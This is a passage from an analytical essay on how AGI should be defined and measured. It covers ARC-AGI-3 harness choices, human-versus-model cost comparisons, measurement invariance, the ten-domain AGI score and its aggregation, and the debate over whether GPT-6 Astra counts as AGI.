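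ARC Prize has largely accepted this distinction. According to the blog Noqta, François Chollet would exclude harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses but still maintains that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard one.

That is a reasonable thing to want from an AGI, but the Standard harness isn't neutral between models. A model that normally reasons in private loses more than one that writes everything into its replies. The interface between a company's servers and its customers isn't a stable boundary around "the model" either. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which began as an outside technique for getting models to reason in steps and was later built into OpenAI's o1. The paper expects other good ideas to be built into models in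 the same way. If a company moved its memory software behind that interface, the Standard harness would count it as part of the model, and the score might rise even though the network hadn't changed. Testers can't fully check for this, because they can't see what runs on the company's servers.

Which system to score depends on what people want to know. Someone deciding which product to buy should look at products with their normal settings. A researcher comparing two ways of training a network should run both networks with the same software, and preferably repeat the comparison with other software, in case the first happens to suit one network better. Someone asking whether any available machine can do something should test the best combination anyone has built.

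### What a human tester may use

Morris and colleagues left open whether the people in a comparison may use tools. ARC Prize's testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter. ARC Prize says that humans and AI received identical information. This is roughly true of what they learned about the games, but they couldn't keep the same information between moves. The testers could remember their thoughts but not write them down, while a model in the Standard harness can take notes but loses any thoughts it doesn't write down.

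The Provider Adapter is closer to an ordinary person in this respect, although few people could remember dozens of grids exactly. To match the Standard harness, human testers would need to take notes and, strictly speaking, have no memory beyond them. For PRO-LONG, the setup in which Astra wrote its own maze solvers, a fairer comparison would be with a programmer who has a laptop and enough time to use it. ARC Prize accepts that PRO-LONG's results describe the model and its tools together. Most of the public can't write a search program, though, so giving people equivalent tools would change the comparison group from people with no relevant training to skilled adults, the group used in "Levels of AGI".

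The testers' incentives matter too. They earned more for solving games but got nothing extra for using fewer moves. Some restarted levels to find a shorter solution, but others had no reason to avoid a few unnecessary clicks.

### Moves, money, time and energy

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more moves than people even after learning to solve the games. Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By this measure it learns the games faster than people do. But the measure doesn't count thinking, so a system can use a great deal of computing to predict a move's result instead of trying it. Counting moves makes sense when each move is expensive or dangerous, but less so when someone is waiting for an answer or paying for the computing.

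The comparison looks very different in money. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, so Astra cost around 27 times as much. But people finished only 42% of their attempts, at least on the public games. Including failed attempts and the $5 bonus, each game a person solved cost about $35, so Astra cost about ten times as much. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost 0.067 cents, which would make Astra about 500,000 times as expensive.

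The last comparison is unfair to Astra because its price has to cover chips, buildings, staff and possibly profit, while the brain's figure covers only energy. To compare energy alone, we would need to know how much electricity the computers used during the run. A comparison of total costs would have to include the tester's food and housing, and arguably her schooling, as well as the cost of training Astra.

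Ranking systems by time can give yet another order. In a few hard games, NVIDIA ran AVO with GPT-5.6 Sol as well as with Opus 5. Sol was often quicker to reach the levels that both completed, but Opus 5 used fewer moves, so neither is simply more efficient. Computing limits matter for the same reason. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates systems that played hidden games offline, with one graphics processor for nine hours, from systems that played the public games with unlimited use of the best commercial models.

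### When the system is a group

Some software built for ARC-AGI-3 uses several models or several copies of one model. In Symbolica AI's Arcgentica, an orchestrator that never plays the game itself gives tasks to subagents, which play and send back short summaries. This lets the orchestrator keep track of a long plan without filling up its memory. A leaderboard would list this system as one entry, which is consistent with a definition based on ability.

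Eric Drexler took the idea much further in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that general capability could come from "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating or designing a part. Nobody would have to build a single agent that does everything. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a related proposal, "patchwork AGI", in which a network of agents that each fall short of AGI reaches general ability by coordinating their complementary skills. Tomašev's group worries that safety research has concentrated on a single powerful model, because a check on each agent could miss what the agents can do together.

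A group could be general even if none of its members is. Suppose there are 90 tasks, and each of three specialists beats the median skilled adult on a different 30. If something always sends each task to the right specialist, the group meets that standard on all 90. If it chooses correctly only 80% of the time, and the wrong specialists fail, the group succeeds on about 72. With a pass mark of 90%, whether the group counts as general depends on how accurately the tasks are assigned. If a person assigns them, much of the group's generality comes from that person.

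Long jobs are harder because specialists have to pass unfinished work to one another. If a job needs ten handovers and each goes well 95% of the time, all ten go well only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). So even if every member did excellently on separate tasks, we would know little about how the group performs on a project.

A fixed team of specialists would also have trouble with a task that none of them can do. Drexler answers that the services include developing new services. A critic could reply that whatever develops a specialist for any new task is the general intelligence, and the others are just its tools. But in Drexler's picture, this work is also divided among narrower services, so there may be no such component. Both descriptions could predict the same performance, but they would differ on what happens when someone removes a part. Removing a single general developer would stop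 the group from learning anything new, whereas a group that spreads development across many services might lose only some of that ability.

The main objection to counting groups is that it seems to include too much. A large company can translate, keep accounts and write software, so it comes much closer to being a Competent AGI than the lorry driver does, except that it isn't artificial. Most groups of AI agents also depend on people to assign work, check results and fix faults. A useful rule would be to count only what runs without human help during the test, and to report any help separately. This rule would still be hard to apply to an agent that can find and hire other agents online. The system being tested would change with the agents available, so its result might change within a day.

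### What a comparable score has to state

Two near-perfect results, Astra's 99.9% and Opus 5's 100%, show how much information has to accompany a number.

| Fact to state | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | Claude Opus 5, 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | ARC Prize | NVIDIA |
| Model settings | High reasoning effort | A different setting from ARC Prize's high-effort run |
| What the software keeps between moves | Hidden reasoning, with summaries of long conversations | Lasting memory of earlier attempts |
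| Tools and other agents | No extra tools by default | A coding agent adapted to the games, with a supervisor |
| Human help during play | None reported | None reported |
| Test material | 55 semi-private games | 25 public games |
| Number of runs | One at each of six settings; this is the best | One full run reported |
| Resources | $18,817 | 6,624 moves; cost not reported |
| Human comparison | Median of first-time players who finished the level, without notes or code | The same |

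## Whether the same test measures the same thing in different systems

ARC Prize compared Astra with people who had played the same games, but the scores may not measure the same ability. An arithmetic test written in English is partly a test of English for a pupil who has just moved from France, so she may score lower than a classmate who is no better at arithmetic.

A test has measurement invariance if equal ability gives the same distribution of scores in every group. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) states the condition as

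F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all x, w and v

Here *x* is the score, *w* is the test-taker's ability, *v* is their group, and *F* is the distribution of scores. Once we know someone's ability, learning their group shouldn't change the scores we expect from them. The groups can still differ on average, just as a tape measure is invariant between adults and children even though adults are taller.

In a digit-span test, a tester reads out a list of digits and the test-taker repeats them in order. The lists get longer until the test-taker makes mistakes, and most adults reach about seven digits. Psychologists use the result to measure working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. Suppose a person, an LLM and a database all take the test.

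- The person has to remember the early digits while later ones arrive, and soon loses some.
- The LLM still has every digit in its input when it answers, so it is more like someone reading from a sheet of paper. It could probably repeat hundreds.
- The database writes the digits to a disk and returns them exactly. Its span depends on the size of the disk.

Suppose another test, such as following a story in which characters keep swapping seats, shows that the person and the LLM are equally good at holding and updating information. The person might still have a 1% chance of repeating 20 digits, while the LLM has a 99% chance. Their scores differ although *w* is the same, so the digit-span test isn't invariant between them.

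The database can't follow the story, and it may have no working memory for *w* to describe. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* points out that invariance is defined only for a population that has the trait being measured. A long digit span shows that the database stores digits reliably, but it doesn't suggest an aptitude for mental arithmetic, as it would in a person.

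### What happens when models take human tests

Personality questionnaires provide some of the clearest evidence. Many include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am usually quiet", and people who agree with one tend to reject the other. *GYROval* (2026), a paper presenting a benchmark of cultural values, reports a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Scores on the two kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, but between +0.61 and +0.81 in the models, so a model that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with its opposite. Response bias explained 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, but 9% to 16% in people's.

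In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 LLMs tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. The scores didn't match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and in some cases the correlation was negative.

A questionnaire relies on people to describe themselves, and an LLM may have no stable character to describe. Tests of ability have right answers, so a habit of agreeing does less damage, but they can have other problems. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test-taker works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes and picks the missing piece. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report that the best models score 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzle in words than when given the picture. The rule is the same in both versions, and most people would probably find the written one harder. Khoja and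 Hiscott conclude that the models' weakness is mainly in perception. If so, a low score on the picture version means something different for a model than for a person with normal sight.

When a test isn't invariant between people and LLMs, either the test is flawed or the ability itself is different in the two groups, according to *Position* (Sühr et al., 2025), which urges researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests. To check for invariance, researchers estimate how scores depend on ability in each group and compare the estimates.

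*GYROval* notes that some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding, while others reply that ignoring it distorts the conclusions. Some questionnaires aren't strictly invariant even between groups of people. A test that departs slightly from invariance can still be useful, but the digit-span test departs so much that a database can score far higher than anyone who has ever lived.

### An AGI score based on human psychology

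*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to apply human tests to the whole of general intelligence. It counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it bases its tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists built the theory from over a century of factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory.

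Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Domain | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning | 0 | 7 |
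| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, simple sums | 3 | 3 |
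| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain consists of smaller tasks, most worth a point or two. For example, arithmetic is worth two points, one for calculations and one for word problems. The score excludes physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks and suggest some existing datasets, but they let graders use the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to game, but it also means two graders could give the same model different totals.

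*A Definition of AGI* gives its ten domains equal weight because it is unclear which abilities matter most in AI. In people, reasoning about unfamiliar problems strongly predicts performance on other tests, but the paper warns that this may not be true of AI systems. That caution is sensible, but the same doubt applies to the ten domains, which psychologists identified by studying which abilities go together in people. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that is very rare in people.

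In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published scores don't cover any 2026 models. In a later note on his article, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast of a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028. Newer models have probably narrowed some of GPT-5's gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues relate their "adaptation" task, on which GPT-5 scored zero, to ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which Astra did so well, but the adaptation task is worth only one point.

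### Whether notes can count as memory

The ten points for long-term memory storage depend heavily on the rules of the test. A tester might give the system facts about invented people and ask about them after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The questions have to come in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. GPT-5's weights don't change after training, so it can't recall the facts in the new session.

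Developers often get around this by keeping a long record in the model's input or letting the model search stored documents (retrieval-augmented generation). Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that long inputs are inefficient, require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and won't be enough for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated information. They also argue that searching documents hides the model's inability to reliably recall what it learned in training, and doesn't replace a lasting memory of its own experiences. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, and Khoja and Hiscott similarly suggest "durable weight updates".

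Part of this argument is about ability. If an LLM with a long input can't keep track of a project for six weeks, it will do badly on six-week projects, however it works internally.

The ban on tools is harder to defend in the same way. Suppose two products correctly answer every question about last week's conversations, one by saving the facts in a file and the other by changing its weights. Under an architecture-neutral definition, they have shown the same ability. But if the tester counts the file as an external tool, the first product gets no points and the second gets full marks.

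Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that psychologists don't let people bring a notebook to a memory test. That rule is reasonable for people because a notebook clearly isn't part of the person, but it is much less clear what counts as part of a software system. A module that adjusts a network's weights is also something developers add. A database has no memory except its files, so it would easily pass some tests of exact recall, while an LLM that normally uses the same database could fail them because the tester had disconnected it.

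Their rule is therefore partly a judgement about architecture, or at least about which components belong to the system. They are fairly open about this, since they want to know whether a system has the narrow abilities that people have, and not only whether it can get the same results by compensating for missing ones. They are less strict about images, giving points for generating complicated pictures even though they acknowledge that people often need tools to do this.

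A tester could avoid the problem by reporting two scores, one for the network alone and one for the product with its notes. The product would still have to manage the notes well. It might save the wrong things or fail to find them later, and the 48-hour tests would detect this.

### Averages that hide a zero

Even if everyone accepted the ten scores, they would still have to decide how to combine them. Suppose system A gets 10 out of 10 in three domains and 0 in the other seven, while system B gets 3 in all ten. Their averages are the same:

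A: (3 × 10 + 7 × 0) / 10 = 3

B: (10 × 3) / 10 = 3

Both therefore score 30%. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

A: (10³ × 0⁷)^(1/10) = 0

B: (3¹⁰)^(1/10) = 3

By the geometric mean, A scores 0% and B still scores 30%, because a zero in any domain makes the whole score zero. An ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires a reasonable level in every essential ability. He uses a family of means that includes both kinds:

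M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

The scores are *s₁* to *sₙ*, and *p* sets how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

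| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's overall score | 7% | 24% |

(His average for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.)

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because its score for memory storage is zero. It comes out as 16% because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working. If he had chosen a number a million times smaller, the result would have been about 4%. The overall score of 24% depends much less on this choice, and with a true zero it would be about 22%.

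But Fourati's measure is very sensitive to a single domain. A system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in the tenth would average 90%, but its overall score on his measure would be below 40%. If GPT-5's memory storage score improved from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would jump to about 54%.

The result also depends on how finely a test divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning when Fourati averages the five parts of that domain, but 5% when he takes their geometric mean, because it scores zero on one part. Adding more subtests makes a zero more likely.

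Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with difficult benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, and his figure of 24% for the model is closer to those scores than 58% is. This is weak support because ARC-AGI-2 tests one kind of reasoning, and there is no particular reason its scores should match a measure of balance across ten abilities.

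A deaf mathematician presents a more serious problem. She might score zero on auditory processing, which would make her geometric mean zero, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Even her ordinary average would drop by ten points. Any way of combining the domains has to distinguish abilities that general intelligence requires from those that most people happen to have.

Strict measures make more sense when one system has to do a job alone and the job needs every ability. If a person can supply the missing memory, the average may better indicate how useful the system is. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a score of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. That is better than reporting either total, although a law or contract that refers to AGI will still need a rule for turning ten scores into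 a yes or no.

### Two ways to misjudge a machine

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, what it can do under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, while an anxious student may be competent but perform badly. They think researchers are quick to suspect that an LLM has done well on a test without being competent, but seldom consider that it may have done badly despite being competent.

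Auxiliary oversight is the mistake of assuming that a system that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank's work on grammar shows how this can happen. They asked language models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also checked which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. The models often did better on the second test. A model could assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence without being able to answer the question about it, so using only the question would have underestimated the model's ability.

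Unequal preparation can also make the same test measure different things in different systems. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few examples to their input, the models did as well as people or better.

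The opposite mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a machine's success merely because the machine works differently from a person. They imagine an LLM that has learned a general method of addition different from the one people use. They would count this as real competence, but they wouldn't count a giant table of memorised sums, because it couldn't handle new ones. They therefore agree with Ned Block that some ways of producing the right answer don't count, but they judge a method by whether it generalises.

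Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so nine plus five is two. The network first memorised answers and later developed a general method, which treats numbers as angles and combines them with trigonometry. Hardly anyone does sums this way, but the method works on sums that weren't in the training data. Anyone who insisted on the human method would have to deny that the network can do modular addition.

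Someone testing the same network could also commit auxiliary oversight, which means taking a failure as a lack of ability when something else caused it. The network kept failing new sums for a while after it had developed a general method for solving them, because its memorised answers interfered with that method.

These ideas help interpret the AGI score. Concluding that a model can't reason because it fails the picture version of Raven's matrices would be auxiliary oversight. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this by giving half the points to a version in words. Refusing to count a memory because it is stored in a file could be mechanistic chauvinism, unless the file works badly.

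One could excuse every failure in this way. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that LLMs could match people on letter puzzles such as "if ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which LLMs do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf count a difficulty as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. Answering questions about grammar is clearly separate from having a sense of grammar, but working out which letter comes next is less clearly separate from solving a puzzle about the order of letters.

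Symbolic systems are even easier to misjudge. Hendrycks and colleagues test deduction with puzzles written in English, such as working out which of four acquaintances comes from Shanghai. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by exact rules, would score zero because it can't read the question. It might solve the puzzle immediately if someone translated it into logic, but the translator would have done some of the work.

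### Whether language models have a general factor

Spearman based *g* on correlations across many people, and researchers can look for a similar factor across many language models.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed test scores from 591 language models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). One general factor explained 66% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. They suggested that part of the difference might come from people getting tired or losing concentration, and acknowledged that their tests covered a narrower range than a full human intelligence test. They declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence because they would expect that to include spatial as well as verbal ability.

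Later studies also found a strong factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, and one factor explained 75% of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure was 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. A second, much smaller component separated school maths problems and short programs from competition maths and graduate-level science. But in 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. These percentages depend on which models and tests researchers choose, so the rise from 66% to 90% doesn't show that LLMs are becoming more general.

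A general factor might mean that LLMs have a shared ability that they use in every task. It might also arise because some models are bigger than others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research, including Ilić and Gignac's, in which many abilities were highly correlated with the computing power used in training. If we tested children aged 5 to 15 on reading, running and drawing, the oldest would tend to do best at all three. The common factor would mostly be age, and it wouldn't show that children read and run with the same ability.

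The factor also describes only the differences between models. A group of poor models could have as strong a general factor as a group of excellent ones. If researchers added Deep Blue, a pocket calculator and a database to the 156 LLMs, the correlations would probably weaken, although the LLMs would not have changed.

The strong factor seems to conflict with GPT-5's very uneven scores on the ten domains. A likely explanation is that popular benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and programming, and rarely test whether a model remembers something from a week earlier. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* itself warns that many benchmarks measure much the same thing. We therefore don't know whether scores on memory, hearing and vision would reflect the same factor.

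None of this establishes measurement invariance between people and LLMs. In the simplest model of a test,

X = λW + ε

where *X* is the score, *W* is the ability, *λ* is how strongly the score depends on it, and *ε* is everything else. Invariance requires this relationship to be the same in both groups. To check, researchers would have to give people and LLMs the same tests, and finding a general factor in each group separately isn't enough.

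### Tests that could also score a symbolic system

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to replace human tests with tests designed for AI. One reason is that LLMs' answers to human questionnaires can be extremely unstable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study in which the same model could produce nearly opposite personality profiles when the researchers reworded the prompt. The paper's own questionnaire was designed for LLMs, but the models' descriptions of themselves still didn't match their behaviour, so writing new questions doesn't guarantee a valid test. The questionnaire is also a personality test, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work for general intelligence.

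A test designed for LLMs might be no use for a symbolic system. Cyc, for example, has no personality to report and may not accept a prompt in ordinary English. A test designed for AI in general would have to define the ability it measures without assuming a particular interface. Such a test would also be hard to use to show that a machine had reached human level, because that requires giving the test to people, which raises the problem of invariance again.

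Another approach is to describe the tasks in more detail. In 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed rating each question on how much it demands of various abilities, such as reasoning or knowledge. The tester then looks for the level of demand at which a system succeeds about half the time. In a simple version with one ability, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

where *d* is the demand of the question and *a* is the system's ability. A system with an ability of 3 would answer 88% of questions at level 1, 50% at level 3 and 12% at level 5. The result also helps to predict how the system will do on a new question, once someone has rated it.

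In principle, this could work for any system that can attempt the questions, but the same question may not be equally demanding for every system. Multiplying two six-digit numbers is much harder for people than multiplying two one-digit numbers, but both are equally easy for a calculator. For a theorem prover, the difficulty of a puzzle depends largely on how many possible steps it has to search, so it might solve a problem that most people can't and run out of time on one that a child could do. If a system's success doesn't fall steadily as the rated demand rises, *a* isn't a good summary of its ability, but the ratings at least make it possible to see when this happens.

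Google DeepMind's 2026 framework still compares systems with people, and it reports a separate percentile for each of ten faculties instead of a single score. A mathematician's deafness would therefore not lower her percentile for reasoning. The framework has no rule about mechanism, so a symbolic system could be tested if it could read the tasks. A database might be in the top percentile on some memory tasks and at the bottom on almost everything else. Those results would describe the database fairly, but its percentile for memory would have the same problem as its digit span.

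| Approach | What a score means | A theorem prover's result |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | Points for tasks that a well-educated adult can do | Nearly zero, unless someone translates the questions |
| Tests designed for AI | Depends on the test; no direct comparison with people | None if the test assumes an LLM |
| Zhou and colleagues' scales of demand | The level at which the system succeeds half the time | Possible for formal questions, if the ratings predict what it finds hard |
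| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | Position among ordinary adults on each faculty | Possibly high on some reasoning tasks, very low elsewhere |

In all four approaches, the tester has to decide how to handle translation. If the theorem prover gets its questions in logic, an LLM should have the chance to answer in that form too, and the tester should report who did the translating. Connecting the prover to an LLM would let it read English, but the test would then score a neurosymbolic system.

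Checking for invariance statistically is also much harder with symbolic systems. Ilić and Gignac could compare 591 LLMs, but there is only one Cyc and few working cognitive architectures. With so few systems, a tester can't estimate a distribution of scores at each level of ability. The tester can instead vary the task and see what makes each system fail. Interrupting someone in the middle of a digit-span test will usually make them forget some digits, while the database will lose none. The tester can then see that the test measures working memory in the person and storage in the database, but only by considering how each produces the answer.

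## Proposals for what the term should refer to

Before choosing a meaning for "AGI", we need to know how much of the disagreement is about the term and how much is about the machines. One way to find out is to ban the term and see what people still disagree about.

### Verbal disputes

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), starts from a story by William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means being to the north of it, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, behind it and on its other side. Two people could agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment and still argue about whether he went round it.

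Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises because people disagree about what a term means. His test, the "method of elimination", has three steps:

1. Ban the term and its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence, in the words that remain, that people still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough guide, settling the new sentence either way should settle the old one.
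3. If there is such a sentence, and the disagreement about it isn't verbal too, the original dispute was at least partly about the world. If there isn't, it was probably only about the word.

The test has an exception, because some concepts may be so basic that nobody can express them in other words. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, but those disagreements would still be real.

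When people define the same term differently, Chalmers gives each definition its own subscript. If one person defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants and another defines it as the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices, the first is called freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. The two people can then ask whether they disagree about freedom₁ or freedom₂.

Yudkowsky (2008) had already recommended something similar in *Taboo Your Words*. Two people who argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound in an empty forest can stop once one says "acoustic vibrations" and the other says "auditory experiences". The method also applies to people who seem to agree. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would expect artificial intelligence within thirty years. If they had to describe what they expected to see without words like "computers" or "think", they might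 discover that they expected quite different things.

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, personally believes it has reached AGI. TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, and reports that Brockman told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves. Siegler notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

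Others were more doubtful. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reported. Gary Marcus called his first reaction, reproduced in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, very tentative. He found Astra impressive, but denied that success on ARC Prize's games proves AGI and expected "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

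To apply the test, we have to ban "AGI" and also "general intelligence", "human-level" and "smarter", which would bring the same argument back.

| What people can still ask | Where they stand | Word or machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Can Astra learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical tester? | Nobody here denies it, given software that manages its memory | No dispute |
| Is it reliable on open-ended work? | OpenAI is confident; Marcus expects many failures | Machine |
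| Can it come up with original ideas? | Goertzel sees no creative spark; OpenAI credits it with new mathematics | Machine, once they agree on what is original |
| Should it have to manage without that memory software? | ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should; OpenAI prefers its products' usual settings | Word |
| Should it have to do things that very few people can? | Marcus's list of tasks includes some; "smarter than humans" leaves it open | Word |
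| How much evidence should there be before an announcement? | Knoop wants more than Brockman does | Neither; they differ on the standard of proof |

The clearest disagreement about Astra is over its reliability. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" on demanding professional work. Marcus suspects that Astra does best where someone can check the answer. Researchers could test this by giving Astra several hundred ordinary jobs, some with easily checked answers and some without, and counting the serious mistakes in each group.

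Originality is harder to test. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped to lower it to 186. That seems to count against Goertzel, but it is unclear from "helped" who had the main idea. Mathematicians can look for the answer in the proof and the abridged record of the model's reasoning, both of which OpenAI has published.

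The launch post also gives a reason to doubt that anything very general changed on 3 September. Its table lists scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests from several fields: 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis revised the index soon afterwards, and on 7 September Astra and Fable 5.1 shared the lead. Anyone who thinks Astra is AGI because of its breadth should probably think the same of Fable 5.1. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are a better reason to single it out.

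Marcus would like to see Astra attempt ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose for a bet. Four are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film. Two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what anyone can do, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Someone replying in the forum thread objects that nobody uses tasks like these to measure human intelligence.

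Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses critics of moving the goalposts. It says Marcus helped develop the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, and then turned to the ten tasks, some of which sound more like superintelligence. Forrester is right that the standards differ. But Marcus and Brundage wrote the list of tasks in December 2024, before Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition and long before Astra, so Marcus can't have written it to exclude Astra.

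Subscripts can distinguish two meanings of the term. AGI₁ is a system that can do most of what a well-educated adult can do on a computer, and AGI₂ is one that can also do most of the ten tasks. If Astra turned out to be reliable at office work but never wrote a good book, Brockman and Marcus could agree that it was AGI₁ and not AGI₂. They would then disagree only about which of the two should be called AGI.

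A claim by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, does worse on this test. His whole post on 6 September was "AGI has arrived", and removing the term leaves nothing to check. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", which seems fair.

In *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, López de Mántaras calls the claims about Astra a marketing strategy and argues that its fluent language leads people to imagine a mind that isn't there. If he means that Astra has no conscious thoughts, he might have no way to say so if "mind", "thinking" and "conscious" were banned. His disagreement could be one of Chalmers's exceptions, so failing to restate it without those words wouldn't show that it is merely verbal.

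The argument about Astra is therefore partly verbal. People who only want to know what Astra can do could drop the word "AGI" and test how reliable Astra is. But Chalmers points out that the choice of word has practical consequences when the word appears in a law or contract, or carries approval or blame. "AGI" has appeared in contracts and impresses investors, so what it should refer to still matters.

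### Neutral, narrow or qualified

Most proposals fall into five groups.

| Proposal | What it covers | What it excludes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the term neutral and state the system boundary | Any machine, or group of machines, that meets the standard | Only systems that fall short | Long, detailed claims |
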